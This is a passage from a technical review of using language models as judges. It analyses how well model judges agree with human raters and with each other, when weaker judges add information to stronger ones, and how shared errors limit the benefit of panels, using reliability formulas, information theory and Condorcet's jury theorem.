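All these correlations are low partly because individual raters are noisy. A standard correction estimates how well the average of very many models would correlate with the average of very many people. It divides the model–human correlation by the square root of the product of the model–model and human–human correlations. This gives 0.418/√(0.530 × 0.474) = 0.83 for task quality, 0.58 for linguistic acceptability and 0.67 for hallucinations. These estimates are rough because the correction assumes that raters' individual quirks are independent. They suggest that noise explains much of the shortfall on task quality, but that on the other two criteria the models'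 consensus differs from the people's.

A single checkable criterion is weak evidence that checkability explains the gap. The gap also varied greatly between languages and almost disappeared in Telugu.

The second set, Community-Health, has 2,430 answers to medical questions. When judges chose between two answers, the average kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people. Noise in the human labels may explain some of this gap, but the researchers could not measure how well people agreed with each other because the published labels do not identify individual annotators. Models and people may also prefer different advice, as they did in a few examples the researchers picked by hand. On a question about pets and allergies, the models favoured advice about special air filters and vacuum cleaners, while people wanted an answer to begin with handwashing and ventilation.

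### The same reference for judge and person

Comparing a judge with people is fair only if both are measured against the same kind of reference. On task quality, the average judge had a correlation of 0.418 with a single rater, while the raters had a correlation of 0.474 with each other, so the judges did worse than people. The average judge's correlation with the mean of all three raters was 0.519, and comparing that with the 0.474 between single raters would wrongly make the judges look better.

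The mean is an easier target because averaging cancels some of each rater's quirks. If the raters are about equally good, the size of the advantage follows from a simple formula, where k is the number of raters in the mean:

r(judge, mean) = r(judge, one rater) × √[k / (1 + (k − 1) × r(human, human))]

With three raters this gives 0.418 × √(3/1.948) = 0.519, exactly the reported figure. Averaging therefore accounts for the judges' whole apparent lead.

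Mukherjee and colleagues avoided the problem by holding out one rater and averaging the other two. They compared the held-out rater and each judge with that same average, then repeated this for each rater. The held-out rater's correlation with the average was 0.55, and the average judge's was 0.49.

### Agreement as an angle

The researchers report most of these results as angles. They subtract a rater's average from each of that rater's scores and treat the 1,182 results as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two raters' arrows equals the correlation between their scores, so:

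θ = arccos |r|

A correlation of 1 is an angle of 0°, 0.5 is 60°, and 0 is 90°. The angle adds no information, but it shows more clearly how much we can infer about one judge's quality from another's. If judge A is 26° from the experts (a correlation of 0.90) and judge B is 26° from A, then B is at most 52° from the experts, which means a correlation of at least 0.62. B's agreement with A is therefore evidence of B's quality when A is known to be good.

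The guarantee does not hold at the levels of agreement found on task quality, where a typical judge was 65° from an individual person and 58° from another judge. Those angles allow the second judge to be anywhere from 7° to 123° from that person, a correlation anywhere from 0.99 to −0.55.

### What averaging the five judges achieved

Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the scores of every possible combination of the five judges and compared each panel with the matched reference. A smaller angle means better agreement with people, and the table gives the corresponding correlations in brackets:

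| Criterion | Average single judge | Best single judge | All five averaged | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° (0.49) | 55.3° (0.57) | 51.2° (0.63) | 56.4° (0.55) |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° (0.25) | 67.3° (0.39) | 67.6° (0.38) | 64.4° (0.43) |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° (0.29) | 70.8° (0.33) | 65.5° (0.41) | 63.8° (0.44) |

On task quality, two judges were enough to pass the human level on average. On the other two criteria, averaging reduced the angle by nearly 8°, but five judges still fell short of the human level. The comparison favours the panel because it sets an average of five judges against one person, so passing the human level on task quality does not mean that five models are as good as five people.

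The researchers also estimate that no number of such judges would reach the human level on the two subjective criteria. Their projection levels off at 66.5° for linguistic acceptability and 64.6° for hallucinations. It assumes that each added judge brings about 0.6 times the previous judge's gain, but the gains from plain averaging shrink more slowly than that.

The averaging formula above also works for judges if agreement between models replaces agreement between humans. For hallucinations, it predicts 65.2° for five judges, close to the observed 65.5°, and predicts that about eight would match the held-out person. The three extra judges would have to be as good as the first five and no more similar to them than those five are to each other, and such judges may be hard to find. For linguistic acceptability, the formula levels off at about 65°, too close to the human level of 64.4° to show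 whether a larger panel could match it. The finding that panels fall short is secure for up to five judges but uncertain for larger panels.

The more relevant comparison is with the best single judge. Mukherjee and colleagues give its angles on the two subjective criteria as 67.3° and 70.8° without saying which is which, so the table follows the order in which they discuss the criteria. When they split the answers in half at random, the ranking of the five judges was more stable on linguistic acceptability (a correlation of 0.97 between halves) than on hallucinations (0.74). This supports the table's ordering, since one would expect a more stable ranking if one judge stood out on linguistic acceptability.

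On this reading, the panel's lift was about +0.06 on task quality, +0.09 on hallucinations and slightly below zero on linguistic acceptability. If the two angles should be swapped, the panel beat the best judge on all three criteria. The researchers used the test answers to pick the best judge, so the true lift may be slightly higher.

Adding weaker judges helped most on hallucinations, where the models agreed with each other much less than the people did. Agreement between models can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a task where adding weaker judges still helps. When one judge is clearly better than the other four, as seems to be the case on linguistic acceptability, giving them all equal weight can cancel the benefit of combining them.

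A few human ratings may help more than extra judges. On Community-Health, including up to three human-rated examples in the prompt raised the correlation of Sarvam-M, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, from 0.106 to 0.184. With these examples, the smaller model surpassed GPT-5.5, which reached 0.123 without examples, though all three correlations are very low.

### When people disagree about an item

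A reference that pools several people's ratings is most misleading on items they disagree about. He and colleagues reanalysed three studies of judges in software engineering, using the median human rating of each item as the reference. In one study, six volunteers rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to code) explained why the change was made.

On half of these messages, the volunteers' ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. GPT-4 was not clearly better than a single volunteer at matching the median rating on that half. Its agreement with the median was 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for any number of raters. When He and colleagues compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 had seemed far better than a person because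 the volunteers' agreement with one another was only 0.40.

A matched reference does not always remove a judge's false lead over people. Another study had three human ratings for each of 1,163 summaries of computer code. Where all three ratings differed on how well a summary covered the code, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the agreement of a held-out person with the other two was about zero. Much of this difference comes from how the summaries were selected. Choosing summaries on which all three people differed guarantees poor agreement among those people, but the judge's scores play no part in the choice.

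He and colleagues checked this by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater and picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out rater appeared to beat those two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so it was not evidence of superhuman judgment.

Over all items, people agreed with each other more than the original studies' best judges agreed with people in all nine comparisons, though one of the differences could be due to chance. Newer models did not change this overall result. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the older judges in at most four of the nine comparisons.

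He and colleagues also tested two methods that build a consensus from several runs of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They scored them on a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level at which people agree with each other:

| Task | GPT-5.4-mini alone | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message: what changed | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
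| Code readability | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

In CodeVisionary, several agents score the item and then negotiate. SE-Jury combines the verdicts of different judging strategies. Both did somewhat better than the single model on readability, though the margins of error overlapped. Both did worse on the reasons for a change, and SE-Jury scored little better than random. Consensus among versions of the same model can evidently move the verdict further from human judgment as well as closer to it.

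### Judges that agree with themselves

Agreement between a judge's own repeated scores is the easiest kind to get and the least informative. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open-weight judges each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine people were 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Llama was therefore less accurate despite being more consistent, and it scored answers 23 points too high on average.

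The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so human disagreement cannot explain these low figures. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, and removing the part of each judge's scores that tracks the human average lowers it only to about 0.48. Most of what the judges shared was therefore something that people did not reward. The study is small, and all the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact figures may not carry over to better writing.

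The two judges had different strengths. Qwen's correlation with people was 0.506 on mathematics, against 0.026 for Llama, while Llama was ahead on following instructions, with 0.462 against Qwen's 0.154. Each category had only 60 answers, but differences like these could make a panel worthwhile, and the overall agreement between the two judges does not show them.

High agreement with people can also be ambiguous. Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with three experts. Four of the judges, all open-weight models, agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another, though by a small margin of at most 0.012 in kappa. They call these judges "super-consistent". Their benchmark cannot show whether such models avoid individual experts' mistakes or follow the majority view and miss the subtleties behind a reasonable minority opinion.

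### Near-perfect agreement on a ranking

The highest inter-model agreement in this literature comes from rankings. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), 23 models answered 74 questions from Brazil's entrance exams for judges. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) marked every answer from 0 to 10 using the official marking guides. Their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

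This figure measures agreement on how the 23 models rank by average score, and it is weak evidence of agreement on single answers. Suppose two judges' scores for the 23 models had a correlation of only 0.3 on any one question. If their disagreements were unrelated from question to question, their averages over 74 questions would still correlate at (74 × 0.3)/(1 + 73 × 0.3) = 0.97. Ranking the models was also fairly easy because their average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97.

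The judges agreed much less on how good the answers were. The top model's average ranged from 6.45 to 7.43 depending on the judge, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 of the 23 models a higher mark than the other three judges did.

No human examiner marked any of the answers, so the study cannot show that the ranking is correct. Pires and colleagues write that the agreement "validates" their method, but they acknowledge that the judges might all reward formal or lengthy writing, or miss subtle legal errors. As a check, they had GPT-5.2 write answers with access to the marking guides, and the judges gave these an average of 9.96. The judges can evidently recognise an answer that covers every point in the guide, but detecting a legal error in an ordinary answer would be a harder test.

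The study shows that the ranking hardly depends on the choice of judge, since no model moved more than two places when any one of the four judges was left out. An evaluator who needs only a ranking like this one could use a single judge and cut the cost by about three quarters.

### What inter-model agreement is good for

Measuring agreement between models is a good way to find a judge that behaves unlike the others. Mukherjee and colleagues found such a case by comparing GPT-4 with three people. In a set of labels from an earlier study, GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers had a kappa of about −0.19 with each person, while the people agreed with each other at about 0.54. A figure so far below chance suggests that someone had swapped the labels for the two answers. The researchers left the data out. Comparing GPT-4 with several other models could have revealed the same problem without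 any human labels.

A judge that disagrees with the others may still be right, since it may have avoided a mistake they share. In Magis-Bench, Claude ranked DeepSeek V3.2 three places lower than the panel as a whole did. A lawyer would have to read the answers to tell whether Claude was too harsh or had detected errors that the others missed.

Agreement can also reveal redundant judges, whose verdicts nearly duplicate another judge's. On Community-Health, the scores of Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.72, on a measure much like correlation, while the average for the 14 existing models was 0.16. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee variety.

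Disagreement between models can also point to unclear items. If competent judges disagree, the question may be ambiguous or the criterion badly worded, and a person can check the item before anyone relies on its score. He et al. recommend keeping human review for items on which human raters disagree, though models may disagree on different items.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal mistakes they all make, so the evaluator also needs expert labels on some of the items where the judges agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. On difficult criteria, a small set may not be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues split 405 health answers into random halves and tested in each half which judges did better than chance. The two resulting lists of judges matched hardly more than chance would predict.

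## When a weaker judge adds information to a stronger one

Complementarity is the degree to which a weaker judge's verdict helps predict the expert's label once the evaluator knows the strongest judge's verdict. A fairly accurate judge can have no complementarity if its verdicts are effectively the strongest judge's with random errors added. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove complementarity either, because a judge can disagree often simply because it is often wrong.

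### The information that remains

Let Y be the expert's label, S the strongest judge's verdict and W the weaker judge's. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. A yes/no label that could equally well be either has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is certain has an entropy of 0. Complementarity is then the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; W | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, W)

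This quantity is how much the weaker judge's verdict reduces the uncertainty about the expert's label that remains after seeing the strongest judge's verdict. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the weaker judge's verdict has no relation to the expert's label among items with the same verdict from the strongest judge.

Take 100 invented yes/no items:

| | Weaker judge right | Weaker judge wrong | Total |
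|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Stronger judge wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and each judge makes as many mistakes on one as on the other. The stronger judge's verdict alone is right with probability 0.80, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The stronger judge is right 84% of the time when the two judges agree (74 items) and 69% of the time when they disagree (26 items). Knowing whether they agree lowers the average uncertainty to 0.705 bits, so the weaker judge removes 0.017 bits, about 2% of the uncertainty that remained after the stronger judge's verdict.

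The stronger judge's verdict is the better guess whether or not the weaker judge agrees, so this information does not change the evaluator's yes-or-no answer on any of the 100 items. It changes only the evaluator's confidence, from 80% on every item to 84% on some and 69% on others. Complementarity is therefore necessary for lift but does not guarantee it.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the evaluator knows exactly how reliable each judge is, adding a judge never worsens the best possible probability estimates, and it improves them only if the conditional information is positive. In Li's model, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts.

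In practice, the evaluator has to estimate each judge's reliability, and weak judges can then make the combined verdict worse. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs with objectively correct choices, a weighted vote of 38 judges was right on 73.9% of pairs, while a vote of the top three was right on 80.3%. Li reports that a further rescaling step puts the full panel ahead, with an average log loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct answer) of 0.016. That figure is hard to believe, because log loss is at least 0.69 on every pair where the panel favors the wrong answer. An average of 0.016 would mean the panel favored the wrong answer on at most about 2% of pairs, and rescaling should not reduce its errors that far from 26%.

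### From an oracle's score to a real gain

On eight of the 100 items, only the weaker judge is right, so an oracle that always picked the right judge when the two disagreed would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%. Without an oracle, an evaluator needs a rule for choosing between them. Always following the weaker judge when they disagree would gain those eight items but lose the 18 that only the stronger judge gets right, lowering accuracy to 70%.

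A useful rule must identify the disagreements on which the weaker judge is usually right. Suppose the stronger judge is unsure on 10 of the 26 disagreements, giving "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability, and the weaker judge is right on 7 of those 10. Using the weaker judge's answers on those 10 corrects 7 errors and introduces 3, so accuracy rises to 84.

The direction of the disagreement can serve the same purpose. Suppose the stronger judge is too lenient. It accepts 12 answers that the weaker judge rejects, and the weaker judge is right on 7 of them. In the other 14 disagreements, the weaker judge accepts the answer and is right only once. Following the weaker judge only when it rejects an answer corrects 7 verdicts and introduces 5 errors, a net gain of 2 items.

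Such rules are based on few items. If the weaker judge were no better than a coin toss on the 10 unsure items, it would still get at least 7 right about 17% of the time.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, measured how rarely an oracle's potential gain becomes a real one. Kim formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several documents). In every trio, at least one other member was right on some question that the best member got wrong. Majority voting seldom turned this into a gain:

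| Benchmark | Trios | Vote beat best member | Same, with best member chosen on other questions | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,060 | 9.95% | 16.15% | −3.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,540 | 4.68% | 12.81% | −2.7 |
| MuSiQue | 1,140 | 0.61% | 3.42% | −7.1 |

The average gains are measured against the member that scored best on the same questions, which makes the comparison slightly harsh on the combined vote. The losses occurred mainly because the two weaker members outvoted a correct best member 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Kim's models answered questions instead of grading text. Each had an equal vote, so the study doesn't show what a better voting rule could do.

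In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested four routers, programs that pick one model for each question, which is closer to what a referee does. On a mix of benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and an oracle that always picked the right model for each question would have scored 96.7%. The best router closed 9% of that gap, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and another picked the best model every time. These routers saw only the question, whereas an evaluator combining judges also sees their verdicts and perhaps their confidence, which should make the choice easier.

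Confidence does not help, though, when the judges make the same confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by Jev Choice, a cheaper and faster kind of judge than a language model. Three LLM judges assessed the same items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts matched Jev Choice's. Different kinds of judges can evidently still make the same errors. Some of these errors may instead be mistakes in the reference labels, since all four judges would also be likely to disagree with a label that was wrong.

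### Error correlation

For yes/no verdicts, error correlation compares how often both judges are wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If the judges' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are both wrong on a share d of the items, it is:

ρ = (d − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

In the 100-item table this gives (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.30) / (0.400 × 0.458) = 0.33, somewhat above the average of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten judges. Keeping the accuracies at 80% and 70% and changing only the overlap between the mistakes shows how complementarity depends on error correlation:

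| Error correlation | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges wrong (%) | 6 | 12 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Stronger judge right when they agree (%) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 78 |
| Stronger judge right when they disagree (%) | 63 | 69 | 80 | 100 |
| Information from weaker judge (bits) | 0.077 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Oracle accuracy (%) | 94 | 88 | 83.3 | 80 |

At a correlation of 0.58, the weaker judge adds no information. Its verdicts have the same statistics as the stronger judge's verdicts with one in six flipped at random, so disagreement doesn't show which items are doubtful. Above 0.58, the weaker judge is informative again, because disagreement becomes evidence that the stronger judge is right. At 0.76, the weaker judge shares every mistake the stronger one makes, so disagreement proves the stronger judge right. This helps the evaluator decide how much to trust each verdict, but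 even a perfect method of choosing between the two verdicts would be no more accurate than the stronger judge alone.

Shared errors are a bigger problem in larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, split a new judge's information into parts. When mistakes are equally likely on "yes" and "no" items, the split is:

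I(Y; W | S) = I(Y; W) − I(W; S) + I(E_W; E_S)

The first term is the information the weaker judge's verdict gives about the label on its own. The second subtracts its overlap with the stronger judge's verdict. The third adds back the dependence between the judges' errors, where E_W and E_S record whether each judge is wrong. For the 100-item table, the sum is 0.1187 − 0.1733 + 0.0717 = 0.0171 bits. The third term is positive because some of the overlap comes from shared mistakes, and knowing how the judges' mistakes go together helps the evaluator interpret their verdicts.

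### Choosing models by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if errors were independent, the best panel of any size would consist of the most accurate models. The only reason to choose a less accurate model is therefore how its errors relate to those of the others.

They tested this on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, and 12 models judged whether each proposed answer was right. Their method started with the most accurate model and repeatedly added the model with the highest conditional information, estimated from 80% of the items. They tested the resulting panels on the other 20%.

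In one run, the method's first five choices were GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate), GPT-4.1 (82.2%), Qwen3-235B (77.4%), Kimi K2 (76.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9%). It chose Qwen and Kimi, which are open-weight, over more accurate OpenAI models. The OpenAI models' errors had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 with one another on an underlying scale, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families.

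Five-model panels chosen by information were wrong on 16.3% of the test items on average, roughly 0.6 points better than the best single model, GPT-5-chat, which was wrong on about 16.9%. Panels of the five most accurate models were wrong on 17.0%, no improvement over GPT-5-chat alone. On MMLU, a broader exam benchmark, six models together were wrong on 14.1% of items, about 0.9 points better than GPT-4.1 alone.

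These gains are approximate because the single-model figures come from individual runs. They are also slightly overstated, because five and six were the panel sizes that did best on the test items. The reference was an exam's answer key, so the study shows that weaker open-weight models can add information about factual correctness, but not whether they can do so for matters of expert taste.

A variant that rewarded accuracy and penalised overlapping verdicts, but ignored the error term, did worse. It added Llama 3.1 8B (66.0%) and GPT-4.1-nano (66.8%) straight after GPT-5-chat, and its error levelled off at about 17.3%, worse than GPT-5-chat alone. Using all 13 available models was no better, with errors on 17.1% of the MMLU items, because 13 yes/no verdicts can form 8,192 patterns and the researchers had only 8,000 items to learn the meaning of each pattern from.

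### When a weaker judge deserves weight in an average

Numerical scores make small adjustments possible, so a weaker judge can improve the result without ever overruling the stronger one. Suppose each judge's score equals the expert's score plus an error that averages zero. The errors have standard deviations (spreads) σ_S for the stronger judge and σ_W for the weaker one, and a correlation of ρ. If the weaker judge gets weight a and the stronger one 1 − a, the variance of the combined error is:

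V(a) = (1 − a)²σ_S² + a²σ_W² + 2a(1 − a)ρσ_Sσ_W

With a at zero, this is the stronger judge's own variance, σ_S². Raising a slightly from zero changes the variance at a rate of 2σ_S(ρσ_W − σ_S), which is negative only if:

ρ < σ_S / σ_W

A weaker judge therefore earns positive weight only when the error correlation is below the ratio of the stronger judge's error spread to its own. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best weight:

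a* = (σ_S² − ρσ_Sσ_W) / (σ_S² + σ_W² − 2ρσ_Sσ_W)

With spreads of 1 and 1.5, the limit is a correlation of 0.67:

| Error correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight for weaker judge | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Error variance with best weight | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Error variance with equal weights | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.41 |

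The stronger judge alone has an error variance of 1. At a correlation of 0.50, the best weighting of the two judges lowers the variance only to 0.96, which reduces the typical error by less than 2%. A plain average raises the variance to 1.19. Between correlations of 0.25 and 0.67, a plain average increases the variance even though the best weighting would reduce it. If the weaker judge's error spread is more than about 1.73 times the stronger judge's, a plain average increases the variance even when their errors are unrelated.

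The negative weight at 0.80 corresponds to the last column of the yes/no table. When the errors are this closely related and the weaker judge scores an item far above the stronger judge, both have probably scored it too high, so the best estimate is below the stronger judge's score.

### Similarity adjusted for accuracy

Evaluators often look for complementary judges by measuring how differently they behave. Raw overlap is misleading because accurate judges can differ on only a few items. Two independent judges with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of items, compared with 50% of items for two independent judges with 50% accuracy.

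*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) builds on error consistency, a measure that removes this effect as kappa removes chance agreement. The judges in the 100-item example are both right or both wrong on 74% of items. Independent judges with the same accuracies would be both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Error consistency is therefore (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32, where 0 means no more similar than independent judges. The paper's own measure, CAPA, extends error consistency to multiple-choice questions. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

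Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more accurate ones were more similar even after this adjustment, including those from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. (That measure doesn't work for yes/no verdicts, because two wrong verdicts are always the same.) So the most accurate candidate for second judge is likely to share many of the first judge's mistakes, while less similar candidates tend to be less accurate.

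A training experiment in the same study gives direct evidence that a small model can be right where a much better one is wrong. Goel and colleagues paired small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with larger ones of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. After training on correct answers, the larger models averaged 86.3% and the small ones 79.2%. An oracle that chose the better answer from each pair would have reached about 89.2%, so the small models' extra knowledge could add at most 3 points.

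Larger models trained only on the small models' labels got 42% of those extra items right. They learned more when the two models had been less similar at the start, though the correlation was modest (−0.35) once the researchers controlled for accuracy. A stronger model can therefore learn part of what a weaker one adds, at least through training.

Kim's audit shows that selecting a panel for diversity can favor inaccurate models. One measure of diversity is the share of items on which two models are not both right, which is 38% in the 100-item table. Across Kim's trios, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with low average accuracy, so the most "diverse" trios were the least accurate. Selecting for simple disagreement was little better, since on all three benchmarks, trios whose members disagreed more gained less from voting.

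Among trios with similar best and average accuracy, Kim found that those that disagreed more had larger gains on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, but not on MuSiQue. Trios that shared fewer mistakes had larger gains on all three, although the MuSiQue result could be due to chance. The link with shared mistakes is partly arithmetic, since a majority of three fails exactly when at least two members are wrong. None of the five measures Kim tested improved predictions about new questions much once the accuracy of all three members was known. Kim advises looking for models of similar ability that complement each other and testing the chosen panel on fresh data.

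Li, Yu and Li (2026) make a stronger case for weaker members in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges out of 32 and replaced one or two members. On all four datasets, they could raise the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points by replacing judges ranked 1 to 6 with judges ranked 15 to 32. The judges they removed had largely duplicated one another.

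However, each dataset has 1,000 items, so those gains amount to between 1 and 11 items. The researchers also used the same items to pick each winning panel from thousands of candidates, and they compared the winners with a panel of top judges, not with the best judge alone. The result shows that good panels with weak members exist, but not that an evaluator could have identified them in advance.

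### Testing a weaker judge on held-out items

Because a second judge can also help just by averaging out noise or offsetting the first judge's severity, a test for complementarity has to remove both effects before giving the weaker judge credit:

1. Run each judge several times on the same items and average its scores. The changes between runs show how noisy it is. In Kim's audit, repeated calls changed 3% to 4% of the TruthfulQA answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random variation.
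2. Use one set of expert-labelled items to rescale the strongest judge's scores, fitting the formula *expert = a + bS*. This corrects its severity and its use of the scale.
3. On the same items, fit a second formula that includes the weaker judge, *expert = a + bS + cW*.
4. Compare the two formulas' errors on held-out items. The weaker judge has real complementarity if the second formula is reliably better.

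Extra runs of the strongest judge are a good control. If they reduce the error as much as the weaker judge does, the evaluator does not need the weaker judge. For yes/no labels, logistic regression can replace the formulas and log loss can replace their errors, but the evaluator should also check accuracy, since the probabilities may improve without changing any verdict.

Published correlations are enough for a rough version of the test. After rescaling, a weaker judge should get positive weight if its correlation with the experts exceeds the strongest judge's correlation with the experts multiplied by the correlation between the two judges. Llama, the weaker of the two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, meets this condition. Qwen's correlation was 0.340 with people and 0.531 with Llama, so the threshold is 0.18, and Llama's correlation with people was 0.275. The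 best weighting of the two would raise the correlation with people from Qwen's 0.340 to about 0.358. However, with 300 answers, Llama's contribution is only about two standard errors from zero, and this calculation uses no held-out items.

An evaluator also needs many expert labels to detect and benefit from a small contribution. In the earlier example, where the best weight was 0.14, it would take about 110 expert-scored items to distinguish that weight from zero. With fewer than about 30 items, errors in estimating the weight would on average outweigh the benefit of adding the weaker judge.

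The evaluator needs more labelled items if it also tries to learn what each combination of verdicts means. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared simple weighting with a table that has an entry for every combination, using seven judges on four datasets. Simple weighting had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and clearly lower error in 11 of those. The table did better on artificial data in which the label depended jointly on six judges' verdicts, but only once there were enough labels to fill it. They recommend using separate sets of labelled items to choose the judges, fit the weights and select the final panel, and their experiments used a fourth set for testing.

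A study of counselling quality shows the kind of result such a test can give. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) used judges' outputs to predict expert ratings, each time testing on a collection of sessions held out from the fitting. The figures are rank correlations with the experts:

| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 | Collection 3 | Average |
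|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four judges combined | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.597 | 0.523 |
| Granite 4.1 30B judge | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.575 | 0.448 |
| Qwen 3.6 judge | 0.485 | 0.279 | 0.363 | 0.375 |

The combination beat Granite, the best single judge on average, in all three collections. Most of its advantage came from the second collection, and the Qwen judge alone did just as well in the first. Each collection had only 53 to 85 sessions, so a correlation near 0.5 is uncertain by almost 0.2 in either direction. The gain is consistent with the judges complementing each other, but more sessions are needed to establish its size.

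## How shared errors limit a panel

The usual argument for polling many judges is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It shows that the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right if each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently, but language models tend to make the same errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, which n voters decide by majority. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters, that chance is:

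P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority improves quickly:

| Independent voters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right (%) | 70 | 78 | 84 | 90 | 98 |

Voters can fail the independence condition without communicating. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that anything that influences several voters at once makes their votes correlated. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all. LLM judges on a panel read the same text under the same instructions and learned from overlapping training data, so their votes can be correlated even though they do not see each other's verdicts.

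A weaker version of Condorcet's jury theorem requires jurors' errors to be independent only within cases that have the same shared influences. For example, jurors might err independently in trials with a lying witness. But most of them would be wrong in those trials, so a juror's chance of being right would be below one half and a larger jury would do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

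The same thing can happen in grading. Suppose nine judges mark answers as right or wrong. Three quarters of the answers are straightforward, and each judge is right on 85% of them. The other quarter are fluent answers with a hidden mistake, and each judge is right on only 15% of those. Within each group, the judges err independently. Each judge is right on 67.5% of all answers, and the theorem would give a majority of nine such judges an accuracy of 87%. But the majority is right on 99.4% of the straightforward answers and 0.6% of the misleading ones, or 74.7% overall. Adding more judges of this kind would bring the figure closer to 75% but never above it. A single judge that was right on 80% of both groups would be more accurate than any number of these judges voting together.

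### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts the correlation between judges into a number of effective votes. Suppose k judges make errors with the same variance σ², and the average error correlation between pairs of judges is φ. The variance of their average error is σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

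effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. At the same correlation, larger panels add very little:

| Judges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 32 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.56 |

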